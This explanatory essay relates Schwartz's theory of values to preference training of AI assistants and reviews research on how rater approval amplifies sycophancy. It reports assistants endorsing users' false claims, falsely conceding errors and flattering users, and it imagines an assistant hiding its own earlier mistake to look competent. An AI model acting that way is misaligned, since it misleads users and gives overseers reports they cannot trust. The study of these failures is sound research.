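# Human approval as a source of value conflict in AI assistants, compared with social sanction among people

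## Social sanction in Schwartz's theory and approval in the training of assistants

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests in conversation. Part of that further training relies on human approval. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Users also judge responses, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some developers use another AI model as a judge. From here on, approval means a favourable judgement of a response by any of these people or models.

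A well-known weakness of training on approval is that people sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them or flatters them, even when a more honest or more cautious one would have served them better. Researchers call agreement, praise or validation sycophancy when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Training an assistant on approval may therefore conflict with training it to be honest and to avoid harm.

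Social sanction seems to create a similar conflict among people. A sanction here is any penalty that other people impose on someone for an act, from criticism to exclusion. When someone's friends, colleagues or congregation disapprove of an act, the penalty can make it hard to live by two values at once. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave social sanction a small place in his theory of basic human values, which social psychologists and sociologists use widely. Whether the approval of raters and users gives AI assistants a comparable source of value conflict depends on what Schwartz claims about sanction and on how approval enters an assistant's training.

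### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz set out the theory in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with evidence from 20 countries. He defines a basic value as a broad goal that guides a person across situations and matters more to some people than to others. Honesty, for example, can be at stake at work, in sport and at home, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a specific act, object or situation. Most acts also affect several values at once. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of churchgoing, which may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence for a person at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. On this account, the trade-off among all the values involved guides the person.

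Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of the group.

| Basic value | Central goal | Specific values that express it | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Creativity, freedom, curiosity | Openness to change |
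| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life, self-indulgence | Shared by openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards of competence | Success, ambition, influence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth, public image | Self-enhancement |
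| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Social order, family security | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back acts that would upset or harm others or break social expectations | Politeness, obedience, self-discipline | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Humility, devoutness | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Helpfulness, honesty, loyalty | Self-transcendence |
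| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Social justice, equality, broad-mindedness | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle in this order: self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share one wedge), security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and the further apart two values lie, the more their motives conflict. Two axes summarise the arrangement. The first contrasts openness to change (independence and novelty) with conservation (order and self-restraint). The second contrasts self-enhancement (a person's own success and dominance) with self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). The second axis matters more for AI assistants, because honesty and helpfulness belong to self-transcendence, while success in the eyes of others belongs to self-enhancement.

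The evidence for the circle comes mostly from questionnaires. Schwartz's *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) drew on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most of the samples were of schoolteachers or university students. Respondents rated 56 specific values on a nine-point scale from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance". Multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, turns such ratings into a map on which two values lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Later analyses of the same kind covered 210 samples from 67 countries. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested these on 6,059 people in ten countries. The results largely supported the predicted order.

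These surveys measure people's priorities and do not observe them choosing between, for example, honesty and success. Schwartz predicts the pattern of those priorities from the conflicts people meet when they act, and the questionnaires test that prediction. The circle is therefore better evidence about which broad goals people tend to hold together than about which two acts will conflict in a particular situation. This difference matters when the acts are single replies from an assistant.

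### What Schwartz claims about sanction

Schwartz explains value conflict through the consequences of action. An act in pursuit of one value has practical, psychological and social consequences that may help or hinder the pursuit of another. His handbook chapter *Basic individual values* gives the example of a person who joins a cultic rite against the precepts of their religion. The practical consequence is that the act serves stimulation, because the rite is exciting, but violates tradition, which includes the religion's precepts. The psychological consequence is that the person may sense that the two values do not fit together. The social consequence is that other people may impose sanctions by pointing out that the act is inconsistent with values the person professes.

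That last claim is narrow. The critics show that an act is inconsistent with a value the person claims to hold, and they need not hold that value themselves. Schwartz also says only that sanctions may follow. He does not claim that sanctions are why opposite values conflict, and the point seems to matter little in the theory. Schwartz (2022), a short restatement for a general audience, again mentions the practical, psychological and social consequences but not sanctions.

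A critic could go further and deny that sanction causes value conflict at all. If the people who disapprove are pointing out an inconsistency, it existed before they spoke. The worshipper had broken the precept whether or not anyone from the congregation found out. Sanction would then be only a result of value conflict, so it would give the comparison no cause of conflict to look for in AI training.

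This seems right for much of the circle. In Schwartz's standard example, achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others. A person's limited time and effort are enough to produce that conflict, even when nobody is watching. The same is true of the conflict between novelty and inherited custom. Most of the oppositions on the circle would presumably remain if people stopped criticising one another.

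Even so, the objection does not prove all that it is meant to. People can often live with incompatible values by not looking at them too closely. In the 1994 article, Schwartz observed that people are typically only loosely aware of contradictions among the values relevant to a choice, and may avoid confronting them by seeing just one value as relevant. Once an onlooker points out the contradiction, the person can no longer avoid it in this way. The incompatibility already existed, but the person now has to resolve it with a social penalty attached to one of the options.

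Schwartz also describes sanctions that do not depend on an earlier inconsistency. *Basic Human Values*, his overview of the theory, considers a woman in a society with common gender stereotypes. Other people are likely to reward her for pursuing benevolence and sanction her for pursuing power. The standard comes from the stereotype, so she need not have professed any value that ambition would contradict. The overview also notes that people with strongly ethnocentric peers find it hard to express universalism. Concern for all of humanity may lose them friends in such company, though it does not inherently do so.

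In cases like these, the sanction does make two values harder to pursue together. The woman who seeks power risks whatever depends on the goodwill of the people around her, such as a sense of belonging, which the theory counts under personal security. Schwartz uses both cases to explain why people in different circumstances come to rank values differently, not to explain the oppositions on the circle, so using them as examples of value conflict extends his argument somewhat. On balance, the objection holds against sanction as an explanation of the whole circle, but not against the more modest claim that other people's sanctions can bring two otherwise compatible values into conflict.

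### Values that depend on other people's approval

In the handbook chapter, Schwartz also claims that attaining power, conformity, tradition and part of achievement depends on other people's approval or on avoiding their sanctions. This claim is easily confused with the one about sanction, but it concerns how people attain a value and does not involve inconsistency. Nobody can have prestige alone, for example. Achievement depends on other people to the extent that success means success as they judge it. Schwartz and colleagues narrowed achievement to this meaning in their 2012 revision, dropping competence from the definition.

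Benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate and support one another, but Schwartz distinguishes them by motive. Benevolence gives this behaviour an internalised basis, whereas conformity promotes it to avoid bad outcomes for oneself. A person who values benevolence can help a stranger who never finds out who helped. Schwartz also explained in 1994 that the two values are close because both involve behaving in ways that one's close group approves of. Helpfulness and honesty therefore tend to win approval, but people can attain them without it.

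The approval claim is more useful than the sanction claim for the comparison with AI assistants. Applied literally, the sanction claim would describe a user telling an assistant that it has just contradicted its stated commitment to honesty. Such criticism would push the assistant back towards honesty, whereas the worry about training assistants on approval is that it pushes them away from it. Training on approval instead resembles a situation in which success means being judged favourably by someone else, and that judgement may or may not track anything else of value.

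Dependence on approval leads to conflict only when the people whose approval counts disapprove of something else the person values, as with the woman seeking power. By contrast, a person who depends on the approval of honest friends has good reason to be honest.

### Where an assistant's aims fall on the circle

Developers commonly want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Placing these aims on the value circle classifies their content, as one might classify the aims of a company or a charity, and leaves open whether an assistant has values in any fuller sense.

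Schwartz lists helpfulness and honesty as specific values under benevolence. When Schwartz and colleagues tried to divide benevolence more finely, these two stayed together in a group concerned with caring, while loyalty and responsibility split off towards conformity. Avoiding harm is spread across three other values. The definition of conformity includes restraint from harming others, universalism includes protecting the welfare of all people, and security includes the safety of society. All four values lie in the half of Schwartz's circle that concerns how a person relates to others and affects their interests.

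Pleasing the user is not on Schwartz's list of values, and where it fits depends on why a response pleases. If a response pleases because it helps, as when a clear explanation relieves a student, pleasing is a form of care and belongs to benevolence, along with honesty. If it pleases because it is polite, pleasing belongs to conformity, which is next to benevolence. More precisely, it belongs to what the 2012 revision calls interpersonal conformity, the avoidance of upsetting or harming other people, which is the conservation value closest to self-transcendence. On either reading, the theory gives some reason to expect pleasing and honesty to go together, and no reason to expect them to be opposed.

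The picture changes if pleasing means being judged a success. It then falls under achievement, across the circle from benevolence, and the theory does imply opposition. The same holds if pleasing serves to protect one's image. Schwartz's original list puts the preservation of one's public image under power, and the revision makes it a value of its own, called face, on the border between power and security. An assistant that covered up an error in an earlier answer so as to go on looking competent would be behaving as someone does who puts face first. (Face in this sense is always one's own. Sparing the user embarrassment is a matter of politeness.)

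So the circle supports a prediction of conflict between honesty and pleasing only if pleasing is read as achievement or face, which limits what Schwartz's theory can contribute. A value can depend on approval without being opposed to honesty. Conformity, tradition, power and part of achievement all depend on approval, but the first two lie beside benevolence and the others lie opposite it. Approval-seeking, meaning behaviour that tends to win approval whatever its motive, has no fixed place on the circle.

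In one of the validation studies, Israeli students filled in two questionnaires that measure the same ten values by different methods. Schwartz reports the correlations between them, corrected for how high each student's ratings tended to be. Benevolence on the portrait-based questionnaire correlated at −0.40 with power on the older survey, so students who cared more about other people's welfare tended to give clearly lower priority to status and control. Benevolence was almost unrelated to conformity, which covers politeness and obedience, even though the two values are neighbours on the map. Their correlation was 0.14 when the portrait-based questionnaire measured benevolence and the older survey measured conformity, and 0.09 when the questionnaires were swapped.

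Values that are close together on Schwartz's circle can also conflict. A dinner guest who praises a bad meal gives up honesty for politeness, a neighbouring value, and a friend who tells a nervous speaker that the talk was excellent may be giving up honesty for helpfulness, which falls under the same basic value. Schwartz's ordering does not rule this out. Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so values that look like exact opposites need not be the ones most strongly in conflict, and the theory is not meant to predict every clash between specific items. An assistant's honesty and courtesy could therefore conflict often in particular replies, even when achievement and face are not involved, but the circle would not explain those conflicts.

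People have a way of coping with clashes between values that may be less available to an assistant. Schwartz points out that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, rather than in a single act. A dinner guest can be kind tonight and frank next week. But a user who asks an assistant whether a business plan is sound may ask once and act on the answer, in which case the assistant has to balance candour and encouragement in that one reply.

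Courtesy can be hard to tell apart from guarding one's reputation, because both often lead people to say the same thing. In the 2012 revision of Schwartz's theory, the primary motive of interpersonal conformity is to avoid negative social reactions, but it also leads people to consider what others want. With an assistant, at least one difference is observable. Courtesy affects how the assistant states an unwelcome fact, so if the response omits the fact, courtesy alone is not enough to describe the assistant's behavior.

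### How preference training works

Preference training adjusts a model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers usually first train it on examples of good answers, and then collect comparisons of different answers.

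To make a comparison, the developers have the model produce two responses to a request and show both to a rater, a person paid or asked to judge them, who need not be the one who wrote the request. For example, a student might ask for comments on the opening of a school talk, which states that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. In the first response, the model calls this a gripping start and suggests shortening the second sentence. In the second, it praises the idea of starting with the Wall, but explains that the claim about the Moon is a myth and offers a replacement fact. A rater who knows about the myth, or who checks, will probably choose the second response, but a rater in a hurry may find the first one warmer and more to the point, since the student asked about the opening and not about astronomy.

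When a rater compares two responses, the record usually contains only the responses and which one the rater preferred. The rater's reasons may include accuracy, tone, length, courtesy and agreement with what the rater already believes. Unless the developers ask about these separately, the recorded preference combines them all.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on a large number of such comparisons. It gives any response a score, r, and the usual assumption is that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

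P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is one half. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. If three out of five raters preferred the uncritical response about the Great Wall, and similar pairs came out the same way, the best-fitting scores would put that response about 0.4 points ahead. The reward model does not score truth separately, so it can favour accurate responses only to the extent that raters did, or that accuracy goes along with some feature they rewarded.

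In the last stage, the assistant responds to many requests, and the developers score the responses with the reward model and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. They normally subtract from the average reward a penalty proportional to how far the assistant has drifted from the model they started with. They do this because the reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, and an assistant under strong optimisation can find responses that score well for reasons no rater would endorse.

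Some variants skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. In others, an AI judge, often working from written principles, replaces some or all of the human raters. Developers can also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Companies combine these methods with other training, including on examples of honest answers and of refusals to help with dangerous requests. In all these variants, a judgement of a response changes the model's parameters and so its later behaviour. A user who talks to the assistant months later gives it no reward while it writes, but earlier approval has already shaped its dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in one way rather than another.

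### The argument in four premises

The case for treating approval as a source of value conflict in assistants, comparable to social sanction among people, needs four premises.

1. Social sanction, and dependence on other people's approval, set some human values against each other.
2. Approval shapes an assistant's dispositions, and it rewards agreement.
3. What pleases people departs systematically from what is honest or safe.
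4. The assistant also has dispositions towards honesty and harm avoidance, and the pressure from approval meets them.

Schwartz's work supports the first premise as long as the word "some" stays in it. Other people can make it hard to combine power with belonging, or universalism with the company of one's peers, but they are not the main reason values conflict. If the first premise were false, the other three could still be true, and assistants would still be under two pressures at once. However, the conflict would have little to do with what Schwartz describes, and the comparison with social sanction would be only a loose metaphor.

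Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise's claim that approval shapes dispositions, since this follows from how preference training works. Its other claim, that approval rewards agreement, needs evidence about what raters and users prefer. The Great Wall example shows only that approval could reward agreement.

The word "systematically" is important in the third premise because random rating errors would mostly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. They would make training less efficient but would not produce a lean towards flattery. The argument works only if a pleasing falsehood beats an unwelcome truth more often than an unpleasant falsehood does. A high rate of agreement does not establish this, because an assistant ought to agree with a user who is right and go along with preferences that are the user's own to have. Only agreement beyond that supports the premise.

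The conflict depends on the fourth premise, because an assistant whose only trained tendency was to please would flatter its users consistently and without any internal opposition. Schwartz's account of how people adapt gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. He argues in *Basic Human Values* that people tend to raise the importance of values their circumstances let them attain and lower the importance of values they are blocked from pursuing. One of his examples, from research on work, is that people in jobs that allow freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. Power and security are exceptions, since people value them more when they are hard to get. Steady reward and sanction can therefore end a value conflict in people over time, because they come to care less about the value that is repeatedly sanctioned.

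If preference training did the same to an assistant, honesty that loses approval would fade, and researchers measuring the assistant after training would find one disposition instead of the two required for the argument. The fourth premise holds only if something maintains the disposition to honesty despite the pressure to win approval. Raters who reward accuracy might do this, at least on questions where they can check the answer. Developers' separate training for honesty and for refusing dangerous requests might also do it, if its effects are strong enough to survive the rest of the training.

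## How ratings come to reward agreement

Approval makes an assistant agree with users who are wrong only if the raters' choices produce a reward model that scores agreement above correction, and training on those scores then makes agreement more common. Neither step follows automatically from people liking to be agreed with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out mathematical conditions for each step and measures how often publicly available reward models meet them.

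They count a response as sycophantic only if the user's message conveys a false belief and the response endorses it. This leaves out, for instance, excessive praise for a poem and mistakes the model would have made without any hint from the user. The narrow definition keeps the analysis simple, because one can sort the responses to such a message into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it.

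### From raters' choices to rewards

Statisticians call the formula given earlier for the chance that a rater prefers one response to another the Bradley–Terry model. Turned around, it gives the difference in reward between two responses as the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) )

In the Great Wall example, three in five raters chose the uncritical response, so the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4, which is the number of points by which the uncritical response leads the correction. If three in five had chosen the correction instead, the correction would lead by the same amount.

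In practice, there are many ways to agree with a false claim and many ways to correct it, and their scores differ. The reward tilt is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if one score per response can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the tilt equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, do not affect it.

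This average can differ from the share of comparisons that agreement wins. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning or absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time, agreement still wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the tilt is about −0.09, because a few heavy losses weigh more in log-odds than many narrow wins. In principle, raters could prefer the agreeing response in nearly every comparison and still produce a negative tilt. A survey showing that raters usually prefer agreement would therefore suggest, but not prove, that the reward favours agreement.

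Real preferences may also fail to fit any set of scores. Raters might on the whole prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The fitted reward model can then tilt in the opposite direction from the raters' bias, as it does in an example with four responses that Shapira and colleagues construct. They also show that the tilt is still positive if the bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

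### From rewards to behaviour

The training stage described earlier raises the average reward while penalising drift from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between the two, the result has a simple form. Each response keeps its original chance, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

new chance of response y = original chance of y × e^(β r(y)) / Z

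Z is the average weight over the original model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. β is the strength of the push towards reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. At β = 0 the model stays the same, and a larger β concentrates it on its highest-scoring responses.

The central result of the paper follows from this formula. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

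change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(β r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the original model's responses. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to carry larger weights than corrections, and negative if they tend to carry smaller ones. Under light pressure, the result reduces to an approximation that is easier to read, with p as the original agreement rate:

change in the agreement rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

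So at low β, agreement becomes more common if the tilt is positive and less common if it is negative.

The hypothetical figures below illustrate the size of the effect when all agreeing responses to a prompt share one score and all corrections share another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β if raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, and divides the odds by the same factor if they prefer the correction that often.

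| Agreement before training | Raters' preference | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreeing response, 60% of the time | 39% | 76% |
| 1% | Agreeing response, 60% of the time | 1.5% | 7% |
| 30% | Correction, 60% of the time | 22% | 5% |

In the top row, a fairly mild preference for agreement among raters increases how often the model agrees with the false claim, from less than a third of the time to about three quarters. The effect is large because optimisation applies the same small preference repeatedly.

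The model that starts at 1 per cent has almost no agreeing responses for training to amplify, so the factor p(1 − p) in the approximation is small. A model that reliably answers correctly despite the user's hint should be fairly safe from this mechanism, even with a biased reward, whereas a model whose answers sometimes follow the hint is exposed. As the bottom row shows, preference training can also remove sycophancy just as efficiently when raters reward correction.

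Shapira and colleagues note that under strong optimisation, it is hard to predict from average rewards alone whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, scores 5. Corrections then average only 0.5, and at β = 0.1 agreement rises slightly, from 30 to 31 per cent. But at β = 1 the rare excellent corrections outweigh the rest, and agreement falls to about 7 per cent. Agreement can also rise when corrections have the higher average, if a few very persuasive agreeing responses score far above everything else.

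This analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a training procedure that reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and training stops short of the optimum or finds odd responses that the reward model overrates. The mathematics shows how a preference for agreement could grow, but finding out how often reward models have that preference requires testing them.

### How often the reward favours agreement

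To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

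The tilt was positive, meaning that the reward favoured agreement, on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, and challenges produced slightly more positive tilt than suggestions did. On most prompts, the reward favoured correction. These results fall well short of establishing a general rule that human approval rewards agreement. If the tilt had been negative on every prompt, the second premise of the argument would have failed for these models.

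A minority of prompts can still have a larger effect than its size suggests. Suppose, extending the illustration above, that there are 100 prompts on which the model agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time. Raters lean 60 to 40 towards agreement on 35 of them and 60 to 40 towards correction on the other 65. At β = 1 the overall agreement rate falls slightly, to 28 per cent. At β = 5 it is back at 30 per cent, but the model now corrects nearly every false claim in the larger group and agrees with about three quarters of the false claims in the smaller group. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would see no change, while users who held one of those 35 beliefs would get much worse answers than before.

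Shapira and colleagues then checked whether behaviour moves in the direction of the tilt. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This requires no retraining. Raising N has a similar effect to raising β, except that it depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on how far apart they are. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's error more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt.

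Some of this agreement between prediction and result was expected, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the responses. The test is informative mainly because the responses came from a different model that was not instructed to agree or to correct. This means a tilt measured on rather artificial responses carried over to more natural ones. In a separate check, a model's sycophancy rate was higher after reinforcement learning than before. That comparison is closer to real practice, but it involves only one pair of models.

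The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is rough for several reasons. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer and more assertive prose, which reward models may score highly whether or not it agrees with the user. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The reward models are also small compared with those that large companies use. Finally, in one of the prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement is warranted. If the total includes those prompts, the figure does not measure only agreement with false claims.

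### What raters preferred in existing data

Reward models learn their bias toward agreement from comparisons, so researchers can also look for it in the comparisons themselves. The best-known attempt is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They first showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, adapted their answers to the user. The assistants gave a piece of writing more favourable feedback when the user claimed to have written it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

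These results describe finished assistants and don't show what made them behave this way. To find out whether raters had rewarded such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that were not used to fit it. A much larger reward model trained directly on the text did about as well, so the features seem to capture most of what was predictable.

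Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred, though it was not always the top one. Other things being equal, no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But under the assumptions of the illustration above, a preference of 56 to 44 would raise a model's agreement from 30 per cent to about 59 per cent at β = 5.

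However, raters also rewarded truthfulness, so a response that endorses a user's false claim gains approval for agreeing and loses some for being false. Which effect is larger presumably varies by prompt, depending on how obvious the error is and how much the user seems to care about it. This fits well with a tilt that is positive on some prompts and negative on most.

Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects when they optimised against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses reduced both agreement with users' wrong suggestions and repetition of their wrong attributions. The reductions were larger when the researchers used the same reward model but opened the conversation with a request for truthful answers. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 itself, biased feedback and repeated misattributions became more common,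 although the model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage. The covariance result helps explain why misattribution fell under one procedure and rose under the other with the same reward model. The direction of change depends on what the starting model tends to write as well as on the reward, and the two procedures had different starting models.

In a further experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses endorsing them. The Claude 2 reward model scored these above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This probably had as much to do with explanation as with agreement, since the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time.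 This was a hard test, because the researchers had selected each persuasive response from 4,096 candidates with the help of a similar reward model.

More recent work gives reason to doubt that raters favour agreement in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues take into account whether the user was right. They graded responses in three collections of human comparisons on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and labelled the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

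| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | Users of a public site for comparing models | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
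| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are modest, and ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. The gaps are often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim is correct. Preferred responses are also somewhat less likely to challenge a user without good reason. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when one is right.

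The results for invalid claims are less reassuring and less consistent. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is larger than the gap for valid factual ones. In Community Alignment it is slightly negative, although among that dataset's annotators in the United States the gap for invalid factual claims is +10.1 per cent. Higher stakes do not have a consistent effect either. From low to high stakes, the gap rises from 7.8 to 16.3 per cent in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 per cent in HH-RLHF.

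Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. They seem to be right about the general claim, but their most direct measure of the problem looks more serious when read alongside the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the preferred response was more likely than the rejected response to contain inappropriate agreement by only 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small largely because the two responses did not differ in this respect in 80 to 87 per cent of comparisons, and those comparisons do not contribute to the tilt toward agreement.

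In comparisons where exactly one response contained inappropriate agreement, raters chose that response about 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and almost exactly half the time in Community Alignment. The first two figures are not far from the 60 per cent in the illustration, where strong optimisation turned that preference into a large change in behaviour.

This calculation does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the responses in a pair also differ in many other ways. In Chatbot Arena they usually come from different models, so raters may have chosen the sycophantic response because it was better written. The language model that graded the responses also flags inappropriate agreement somewhat too readily. It matched the majority view of three human annotators on 92 per cent of 299 examples, and all 24 errors were false alarms. Two other language models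 graded a large part of the data and also found a positive overall gap in each dataset, although they often disagreed with the first about individual responses. Nobody trained a model on these comparisons to see what it would learn.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves point out another way that mostly sensible preferences could produce a bias toward agreement. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who prefer agreement are mostly rewarding accuracy. A reward model that cannot check the facts may learn only that agreement tends to score well, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. The bias would then come from how the reward model generalises, even if no rater preferred a falsehood.

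The second premise seems to be true only in a weaker form than its wording suggests. Approval rewards agreement with false claims on some prompts and among some groups of raters, and optimisation can make a small preference of this kind much larger. There is little evidence that raters want agreement regardless of the facts.

### Agreeing with the user and agreeing with the rater

A rater might approve of an agreeing response for two different reasons. If a student believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, one rater may know that this is a myth but prefer the response that agrees because it seems kinder or more supportive. Another rater may believe the myth and prefer the same response because it looks correct. Shapira and colleagues discuss both possibilities, which look the same in the comparison data.

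A rater's wish to support the user and the rater's own beliefs can lead to different ratings when the user is right and the rater is wrong. If a student says that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, a rater who wants to support the student will prefer a response that agrees, while a rater who believes the myth will prefer one that "corrects" the student. An assistant trained on the judgements of supportive raters would defer to whoever is talking to it, which is sycophancy in the usual sense. One trained on the judgements of mistaken raters would repeat popular errors to everyone, including users who know better.

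The existing evidence does not separate the two motives cleanly. In the experiment with 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also showed the responses to crowdworkers, five for each pair. These workers had not written the messages, had no particular reason to hold the user's belief, and could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. Difficulty should have made little difference if they had mainly wanted to be kind to the user, so it looks more as if they were sometimes persuaded or did not know the answer. However, matching the user's beliefs predicts preference even after allowing for truthfulness, which points more towards support for the user. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4 judged the truthfulness, and a rater who shared the user's error would have judged it differently.

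Ratings can reward agreement more when users rate the responses to their own prompts than when strangers do, even if both groups hold the same beliefs. Suppose one person in five believes a certain myth, and raters always choose the response that matches their own belief. If strangers rate the responses to prompts that state the myth, the response endorsing it wins only 20 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour the response that corrects it. If the users who wrote those prompts rate the responses instead, they all prefer to have the myth confirmed, and the response endorsing it wins every time.

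On this basis, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic rewards and assistants when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses. They did not test this, and the three datasets in the Meta study provide only weak evidence for it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and their gap for invalid moral claims reaches +23.4 per cent, against +3.4 per cent among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who judged as if they had written the request. But the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF. And when users were open to criticism, Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer the less agreeable response to an invalid claim (−3.5 per cent), while HH-RLHF crowdworkers still tended to prefer the more agreeable one (+6.7 per cent). The datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so comparing them cannot establish whether the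 conjecture is correct.

A proper test would give the same prompts and responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then train a reward model on each set of judgements. The result would matter in practice because giving raters time and sources to check the facts should help if they mostly reward their own mistaken beliefs, but would help much less if they knowingly reward kindness to the user. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up feedback is the extreme case of the problem, since the person who made the claim always judges the answer.

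## When pleasing the user conflicts with honesty

Raters sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with the user, but an agreeable response can also be honest. The third premise is that what pleases people differs systematically from what is honest or safe. Testing it requires first determining which pleasing responses are misleading.

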